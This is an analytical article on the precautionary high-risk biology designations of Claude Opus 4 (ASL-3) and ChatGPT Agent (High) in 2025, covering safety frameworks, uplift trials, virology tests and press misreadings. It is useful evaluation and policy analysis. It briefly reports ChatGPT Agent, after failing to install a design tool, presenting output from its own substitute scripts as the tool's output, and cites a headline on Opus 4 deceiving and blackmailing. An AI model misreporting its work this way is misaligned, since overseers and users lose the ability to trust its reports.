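# What Precautionary High-Risk Designations of AI Models in 2025 Reveal About Offensive Capability

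## What is a precautionary capability designation?

A precautionary capability designation is a developer's decision to treat an AI model as if it had crossed a danger threshold, without having shown that it has. AI companies make these decisions under their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each made such a designation for the first time, in both cases because of concerns about biological weapons.

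On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports its tests, the company had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold that requires ASL-3. It could not "clearly rule out" that it had, and called the release a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 protections, because it judged that the tests ruled out the danger for that model.

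On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. The company treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, its first use of that level in the field. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges uncertainty about as openly as Anthropic's does. It states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose "a precautionary approach".

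### How a safety framework works

Anthropic made these decisions under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May, and OpenAI under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Both follow the same basic sequence. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger protections, and tests a new model against it. A few senior people then decide from the results whether the model counts as above or below the threshold, and their decision determines which protections must be in place before release.

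Anthropic reserves its full procedure for models that are notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. A model qualifies if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated, or if its results on relevant automated tests match what would be expected from a fourfold increase in "effective compute," a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms. The testers must map how an attacker could use the model, run tests, try hard to draw out its full ability, and forecast how scores might rise before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they apply ASL-3, the company must also check that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4.

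OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert probing or a laboratory study. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level to outside users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

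### The two thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main text of the policy defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have had anyway.

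| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with a basic technical background | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| With what | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | "Significant" | "Meaningful", and enough to enable the person to create the threat |
| Against which baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
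| Time and money | Funding and up to one year | Unspecified |

A novice in this sense has some technical training. In one test, Anthropic counted people with general science and engineering degrees as novices and distinguished them from people with degrees in the relevant specialty. OpenAI's word "relevant" could be read as requiring slightly more training, but its framework gives no example that would settle this.

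Anthropic's policy defines CBRN-3 in two ways. The earlier definition uses "and", so a model has to help at every stage from acquisition to use. An appendix instead defines it as significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons, so help at one stage would be enough. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the Anthropic report that accompanied the release, contains both versions. A model that is strong at some stages and poor at others could therefore meet one definition but not the other.

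Neither company quantified the amount of help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's text does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This is a good objection because those are very different dangers, and it also applies to Anthropic's term "significantly." Anthropic conceded in footnotes that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 is difficult in practice. It keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would trigger stronger protections.

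Because the baselines are fixed at 2021 or 2023, a model released in 2025 can cross either threshold even if it gives a novice only as much help as a rival company's model already on the market. OpenAI does consider other companies' releases, but at a later step, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The evidence behind the designations is mostly biological, although both thresholds cover more than biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and left nuclear and radiological testing to a partnership with the US Department of Energy. OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicators for chemistry too, because it judges that biological threats could do more harm.

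### What the tests can establish

The quantity that both companies want to know is uplift: how much better people do a task with a model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. In a trial with human participants, the experimenters give the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model, and compare the graded results. Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio,

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

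so that a group averaging 60 points against a control group's 30 would show an uplift of 2. The task is a stand-in, such as writing a plan, since nobody can run the real one. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

Both companies measure ability on a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. OpenAI calls for a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". A model that refuses a dangerous question scores badly even if it could answer, and under Anthropic's policy, testers must assume that attackers may trick the model into answering or steal it. The designations therefore concern what the underlying model could do for someone who had got past its protections. They do not mean that a customer of Claude or ChatGPT could get that help by asking.

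The system card for Claude Opus 4 also divides tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation uses tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails them is below the danger threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model could do these tasks and still be unable to guide a novice through the remaining steps. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and a high score on it is positive evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. For one set of virology tasks, Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule out the danger, a score above 80% would point to ASL-3, and a score in between would call for more evaluation.

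Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. The company said rule-in tests are much more complex to run and typically involve trials with people, and it prioritized ruling out danger for the two Claude 4 models. That is sensible for a company deciding whether ordinary protections are enough, but rule-out tests can only show that a model is below the threshold or leave the question open.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds serve a similar purpose, although OpenAI does not use these terms. A score above a threshold means only that the model may have reached the High level. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find better ways to elicit it.

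### Who bears the burden of proof

When testing does not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its designation depends on the developer's default. Anthropic wrote its default into its policy before it had a model that needed a precautionary designation. To keep a model under ASL-2, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

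Anthropic nevertheless described its step in two ways in its release-day announcement. It first wrote that it is "required" to raise its protections if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the policy "allows" the step as a way to "err on the side of caution".

The ASL-3 report partly reconciles the two. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then, partly to be ready and partly to start learning how to run them. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the company was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and said that it might return to ASL-2. On this account, Anthropic acted before it was obliged to. But the system card gives the failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities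 as the reason for the decision, which would mean the policy required the upgrade. The text of version 2.2 supports "required", because the upgrade followed once Anthropic had tested the model and could not make its case. Probably both accounts are partly true. Only the failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities is evidence about Claude Opus 4, or at least about its scores, because Anthropic made the earlier decision before the tests.

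OpenAI's framework has no such default. The Safety Advisory Group weighs test results using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an unresolved case can go to further research. The framework's closest equivalent to a precautionary rule is a commitment to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding. That is much less than treating the model as High, so OpenAI went further than its framework required in July 2025. It explained that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and that small gains add up.

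How far such texts bind a company is disputed. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests evaluations without requiring them and lets the chief executive alone decide to deploy dangerous models. The second claim has a basis in the text, which gives OpenAI's leadership all final decisions and states that the Safety Advisory Group cannot block them. But it is somewhat overstated, because the board may reverse a decision and the framework says that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's default is stricter but also depends on human discretion, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has made its case.

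### Reading a precaution as a finding

Press coverage often failed to distinguish a precaution from a finding. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic had classified Claude Opus 4 as a "Level 3" on a four-point scale, meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". This treats ASL-3 as a rating of the model, which would have been fair under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, when the levels referred to both models and safeguards. Since October 2024, they have referred only to safeguards.

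Coverage of ChatGPT Agent followed the same pattern. In Fortune, Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025) said that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The article also quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that "we can't say for sure" that the model can enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is more definite than the story, which says only that the model "might" raise that risk.

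Journalists were not solely to blame for the misreading. A company invites it by labeling a launch "High capability" without definitive evidence of that capability, and Barak himself had written in the same post that "the risk is very real". Other coverage preserved the uncertainty. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported the view of Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

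The misreading matters to anyone who uses these designations to judge how much AI adds to what an attacker can do. A company deciding whether to add protections has to weigh the drawbacks of adding them needlessly against the danger of releasing a dangerous model without them. When thousands of lives are at stake, it can reasonably act on a modest probability that the model is dangerous. A measurement of uplift doesn't depend on those stakes. A company could give the same designation to a model well past the threshold, one just short of it, or one far below it whose tests were too imprecise to show that.

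## Why could Anthropic not rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4?

Claude Opus 4 did well on some of Anthropic's biological tests and badly on others. People who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon wrote much better plans than people who had only the internet, but their plans all still contained critical mistakes. The model beat human experts on difficult virology questions but scored well below the company's cutoff on questions about biological weapons. Anthropic concluded from these results that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, although it could rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4.

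Anthropic reported ten biological tests, seven for ASL-3 and three for the next level, ASL-4. The company tested several snapshots of each model (versions saved during training) and gave the decision-makers the scores for every snapshot. Most of the published scores are for the final models.

### The planning trial

The test that came closest to measuring uplift directly was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with extended thinking and research tools but without its safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting companies Sepal AI and Mercor and gave them no advice on how to use the tools. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans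 with a rubric that covered the key steps.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold. Its users would have needed to average 70%, seven points more than they did, to reach it. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

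All the participants, with or without a model, had critical failures, which are errors serious enough to stop a plan from working. A score of 63% is a share of the rubric's points, not a 63% chance of success. If none of the plans would have worked, the trial measured how much Opus 4 improved plans that would still have failed. That matters because an attacker with more time might find and fix the remaining errors, but it falls far short of showing that a novice could succeed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published in September, adds that participants with Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group.

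### How precise was the trial?

Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures mean. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, or half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty in each average. They are unlikely to be standard errors, because a standard error of 13 points in the nine-person control group would imply a standard deviation of 39, close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 100 that average 25.

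The two plausible readings give different intervals for the uplift, and both can be worked out approximately by assuming nine people per group. If SE is the standard error of each average, the relative error of the ratio is

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}}{25}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}}{63}\right)^2}$$

and the 95% interval runs from 2.53 divided by $e^{1.96r}$ to 2.53 multiplied by it.

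- If the ± figures are standard deviations, SE is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. Then $r$ is about 0.19 and the interval is about 1.75 to 3.6.
- If they are 95% half-widths, SE is 13/1.96, or about 6.6 points. Then $r$ is about 0.29 and the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4.

Both intervals contain 2.8. The measured uplift was below the acceptable line, but the trial was too small to show that the true uplift was too. Both intervals also lie entirely above 1, which is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but how much it helped remains uncertain.

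The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.5 if the figures are standard deviations, which is entirely below 2.8. If they are half-widths, the range is about 0.95 to 3.0, which extends slightly above 2.8. The trial therefore supports treating the two models differently, though less firmly if the figures are half-widths.

Anthropic would have needed a far larger trial to rule out the risk from Opus 4. If the model's true uplift were exactly 2.53, bringing the top of the interval below 2.8 would have taken roughly 120 people per group, or about 270 if the ± figures are half-widths. With nine people per group, Anthropic could have cleared a model only if the measured uplift was below about 1.9, or about 1.5 if the figures are half-widths. A model much better than its predecessor was therefore likely to end up in the uncertain range whether or not it was dangerous.

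These intervals are probably too narrow, because they ignore uncertainty about the grading. In February 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that model's system card. The Claude 4 system card gives 1.53 for the same model, using a rubric that Deloitte had updated in the meantime. The difference of almost 0.6 is twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit for acceptable uplift. If the update lowered Opus 4's result in the same proportion, that result would have been about 3.5 under the old rubric.

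### Where the 2.8 and 5 times lines came from

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper line, for significant additional risk, was five times the control group's 25%, or 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached that line. Anthropic does not give the range of possible scores in the card.

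The card also offers a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold threshold, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. On that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold uplift. They find the plain difference between the scores a more natural definition, but participants with the model would then have needed to score 105%. Under either definition, participants could not have reached the threshold, because the scale ends at 100%.

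The Sonnet 3.7 card partly explains how this happened. Anthropic had derived both lines for a "real-world" trial and then adopted similar ones for the written exercise. In a real-world trial, the control group might succeed very rarely, so a model could raise its success rate fivefold. Anthropic called its choice conservative because a written plan doesn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or an attacker's persistence. That is a reasonable argument for the 2.8 times line if a model helps more with planning than with doing. It doesn't work for the 5 times line, because when the control group already earns a quarter of the points, even a perfect score is only four times as high.

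The Sonnet 3.7 card used a different threshold, which would have avoided the problem. Before the Sonnet 3.7 trial, Anthropic registered an average score of 80% among people using the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and said that an average below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. People using Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is between the two. The Claude 4 card mentions neither figure.

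Because the rubric is unpublished, outsiders can't tell what a plan that scores 63% gets right. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public, but they doubt that it explains everything Anthropic left out, since disclosing the range of possible scores would pose little danger. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write that this trial can provide valuable information, but that its value may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinize the method. For automated tests, their standard calls for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs.

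Critics can raise these objections partly because Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear danger thresholds for their individual biological tests.

### The long virology tasks

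The strongest automated evidence of risk from Opus 4 came from two long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. The model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. Each task had a design part and a laboratory protocol part. Anthropic set the rule-out threshold for these tasks at 0.5 and the rule-in threshold at 0.8.

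Anthropic reported that Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Opus 4 was above the rule-in line on one task and in the middle zone on the other. Sonnet 4 was in the middle zone on both. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 scores increased its "level of concern", which is a weak conclusion given that one score was above a line meant to indicate ASL-3.

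The 0.83 calls for some caution because it is only slightly above the threshold and later cards restate some scores. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 0.84 for the first task, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives 0.75 instead of 0.72 for the second. Opus 4 was also stronger on design than on laboratory protocols, scoring 0.98 on design and 0.85 on protocols in the first task, and 0.91 and 0.79 in the second. The improvement over earlier models came mainly from design, so it is weaker evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

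The scoring was also generous, because the published "max of 5" figure for the first task counts only the best of the model's five attempts. This suits a test meant to rule out a danger, since it measures the most the model can do. It is less suitable for showing that the danger exists, because a novice may not know which of the five answers is the good one. Anthropic made the same argument for preferring average scores on another biology test in the same card, where an attacker could not check which answers were correct.

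Anthropic had previously given little weight to a score in the middle zone. In February, Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% on a long virology task, and Anthropic still judged it "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The scoring must have changed afterward, since the Claude 4 card describes Sonnet 4 as an improvement on Sonnet 3.7 even though both of Sonnet 4's scores are below 69.7%.

### Knowledge and laboratory questions

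The other automated and written tests were less informative. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic put them to the models. Human graders compared the answers with those of novices, people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates. Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the experts on at least 27 questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17.

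This looks like the clearest evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the grading was unreliable. Anthropic described the test as highly variable, and it gave Sonnet 3.7 a score of 17 in one card and 18 in the other. A difference of one or two questions therefore means little, although only a large grading error could turn 17 into 27.

The Virology Capabilities Test, also from SecureBio, gave the opposite result. Its questions cover problems that arise in virology laboratories, and many include images. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Opus 4 scored 41.1%, according to the card for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7, but all three models scored above the expert average.

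Anthropic had set the experts' average score as the threshold for this test. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that threshold without needing ASL-3, so the company considered the test saturated. Ho and Berg dispute that description because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. The result shows that Opus 4 could answer difficult questions better than specialists, but not whether a novice would know what to ask or could carry out the advice.

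LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the research organization FutureHouse, covers more general laboratory biology. Anthropic used four parts of it and set the threshold at matching human performance on all four. Opus 4 matched humans on three, scoring 0.68 for understanding protocols, 0.69 for working with DNA sequences and 0.55 for molecular cloning. It scored 0.48 on interpreting figures, substantially below the human level. Sonnet 4 was close to the human level on the same three parts. Opus 4 therefore did not reach the threshold, but Anthropic had already written in the Sonnet 3.7 system card that it no longer considered LAB-Bench a valid test for ruling out risk.

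Neither Claude 4 model completed all of SecureBio's test on evading DNA-synthesis screening. Anthropic later found that it had shown the scores for two of the test's criteria incorrectly. In the corrected results, Opus 4.1, which performed about as well as Opus 4, was still far from reliably meeting those two criteria.

### What Deloitte's experts found

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days red-teaming the models, questioning both standard and helpful-only versions to find where they would help or mislead an attacker. The exercise had no numerical threshold. Anthropic asked for a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk.

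The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They found some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors". In the Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic had described that model's errors as preventing real-world success, without limiting this to "many actors". The change may only be a matter of drafting, or the experts may have thought that some people could now get past the errors.

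Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic cited this in its ASL-3 report as one reason for the designation. The testers' judgment is useful evidence because experts can notice kinds of help that a fixed set of questions misses. But Anthropic did not publish their reports, so readers cannot tell what the difference was or how many testers disagreed.

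### Why Anthropic could rule out ASL-4

Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. That threshold concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programs, for example in designing new weapons, so Anthropic tested what a model could add to the work of experts.

Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 on SecureBio's questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.37 ± 0.08 for Sonnet 4 and 0.41 ± 0.10 for Sonnet 3.7. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 0.10. Anthropic treated the similar scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence against a large advance. It also warned that repeatedly comparing new models with the previous one could hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level.

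A second test, developed with the company Faculty, had six computational biology tasks. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of them. Some of the higher scores on the remaining tasks may not reflect real skill, because the models could sometimes find answers in the literature or recall them from training. An expert who spent two days with the models found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

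A trial that Anthropic published later, in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, is consistent with this. PhD-level experts tried to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Those with Opus 4 scored 0.498 on average, an uplift of 1.82 over their control group, and averaged 8.36 critical failures out of a possible 18. For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had set either an uplift above 2 or fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. Opus 4 was fairly close to the uplift threshold but far from the one for critical failures.

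### A judgment, not a formula

The ASL-3 results are easier to compare side by side.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
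| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 41.1% | Above 22.1%, but below Sonnet 3.7 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Near human level on three parts |
| Synthesis screening | Completion of the whole task | Not completed | Not completed |
| Red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

Anthropic's decision does not follow from a strict reading of its thresholds. By Anthropic's definition, a model that fails a rule-out evaluation is below the danger threshold, so the knowledge questions alone could have cleared Opus 4. Its uplift was also on the acceptable side. But Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on the first virology task, which, read strictly, would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic was right not to base its decision on any one result, because the grading was unreliable, the trial was small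 and the virology scoring was generous.

The decision about Sonnet 4 also required judgment. Scores in the middle zone called for more evaluation, and Anthropic had some further evidence. The planning trial showed a smaller uplift, and Deloitte found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model, so the measured uplift of 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. The ASL-3 report overstates the evidence when it claims that Sonnet 4 "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", since both of the model's virology scores were above the rule-out line.

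Each model's performance relative to Sonnet 3.7, the last model that Anthropic had cleared, seems to have mattered most. The ASL-3 report says that Anthropic could not rule out the danger because of Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over that model on key tests. Opus 4 was clearly ahead in the planning trial, on the virology tasks and in the experts' opinion, but not on the knowledge questions. Sonnet 4's improvements were smaller. Anthropic had also warned in February that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. On this reasoning, a judgment that one model is safe no longer covers a model that is far enough ahead of it, even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told Perrigo that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

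That leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion, because the numerical thresholds are in its system cards and not in its policy. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed the numbers in that model's card but asked why the policy was so vague. The question became more pressing when Anthropic dropped the 80% threshold for the planning trial in the Claude 4 card and replaced the one for the Virology Capabilities Test. To reach the virology threshold in February, a model had to perform at expert level in every subfield, but by May it only had to match the experts' average score.

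Outsiders also cannot fully reconstruct the decision. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, although it shared the full assessment with its outside red-teaming and testing partners. The US and UK government AI institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, but the card does not include their findings.

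## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology?

OpenAI had less evidence than Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on several tests, whereas OpenAI found only an "incremental improvement" in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI based its argument on its earlier models, which it considered already close to the High threshold. It wrote that recent gains might each look minor but could together move a model past that threshold.

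On most of the biological tests, ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and rated below High. Its clearest advantage was in finding and combining information from many web pages. It is therefore hard to see from the results why OpenAI designated ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3.

### The warnings from February to June

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. The *Deep research system card* rated the tool Medium, the level below High, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI also warned for the first time that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such a threat, and that it expected them to be able to do so "in the near future". Outside experts who had tried the tool thought it would not fully enable the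 average novice to create one.

OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word in its April *o3 and o4-mini system card*, but its Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI wrote in its new Preparedness Framework, dated the same month, that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biosecurity.

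OpenAI became more definite on 18 June, when its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3 remained below that level. The company also conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. He was more worried about people reproducing threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones.

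These warnings show that OpenAI did not invent its argument in July to explain an awkward set of scores. But "on the cusp" is vague, and OpenAI used the phrase for five months without saying what score would put a model over the threshold. A company that has publicly predicted that its models will cross a threshold may also need less evidence to decide that one has.

### The question sets

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent on four sets of biology questions and compared its scores with those of people, mostly experts. For some sets, OpenAI used a typical expert as the baseline, and for others it used the 80th-percentile expert, who outscores four out of five colleagues. It also used a consensus score, which is harder to beat, so a model can outscore most individual experts and still fall short of it. For one set, the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace,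 Watkins and colleagues, 2025) defines the consensus score as the score of the answers that experts chose most often.

SecureBio's 350 virology questions concern laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. ChatGPT Agent did no better on them than earlier OpenAI models, even in a helpful-only version with web access. Every model beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o from 2024.

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse into short-answer ones. Each question describes a common laboratory protocol with a serious error and the result of following it, and the model must say how to fix the protocol. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience provided the human baselines, a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. ChatGPT Agent outperformed the other models but scored below the human median.

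In April, a helpful-only version of o3 with web access had scored 43% on the same test, one percentage point above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to stop models from finding the answers online, and o3's score fell. If OpenAI had kept the April figure, o3 would have exceeded a human baseline that ChatGPT Agent did not reach.

A third set of questions, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. ChatGPT Agent scored between 63%, the level of the 80th-percentile expert, and the expert consensus of 80%. That is a strong result, but every other model in the comparison also scored in that range.

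Gryphon also helped write long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. ChatGPT Agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% on every stage, and Wallace and colleagues put human experts at about 20%. In February, OpenAI had already described this question set as close to saturation.

### What outside testers found

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. They found it roughly as capable as o3, but better at tasks that benefited from retrieving and analyzing several sources.

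Their clearest evidence came from World-Class Biology, a set of extremely hard questions. SecureBio picked ten that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With only ten questions, a model with o3's average would get four or more right about 5% of the time by luck. Picking questions that o3 tended to fail may also have made its average too low. If its true average were 2.5, that chance would be about 22%. The result suggests a real gain in searching the literature, but it does not show how large the gain was.

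SecureBio found no such gain in virology. It chose 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, 10 that o3 always answers correctly and 15 that o3 usually fails. ChatGPT Agent likewise answered the easy ones and failed the hard ones. It did worse than o3 on small samples from two other tests, but those scores probably understate what it could do. The product had apparently changed during the testing, and it began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches.

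The practical tasks gave mixed results. ChatGPT Agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a DNA-design exercise. It partly succeeded at a simulated acquisition task, where it could get past an error that tended to stop earlier models. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own, as o3 had done after similar failures.

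Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours questioning the model. They reported that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle several connected requests in one session. SecureBio concluded that its ability to work with many sources gave it "some qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. This is a stronger judgment than OpenAI's "incremental improvement", and it supports the designation better than any of OpenAI's question sets.

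Experts from Signature Science assessed a different danger, the design of new biological threats. They rated none of their sessions as Critical, OpenAI's level above High. The model summarized published work effectively but gave them little help in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. These results help explain why OpenAI chose High rather than Critical, but they provide little evidence about whether a novice could use the model to reproduce a known threat.

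OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each, then surveyed them. They gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10. It performed like a subject-matter expert on questions about biology and protocols, and they thought it could do days of research in minutes. It did worse when operating tools, partly because of technical glitches.

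The experts expected graduate students and researchers from other disciplines to benefit most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills. The model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so most of this suggests the model was close to the threshold rather than above it. But the experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI's definition of High has no time limit, so a novice delayed by several months would still count.

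### What browsing adds, and how it distorts tests

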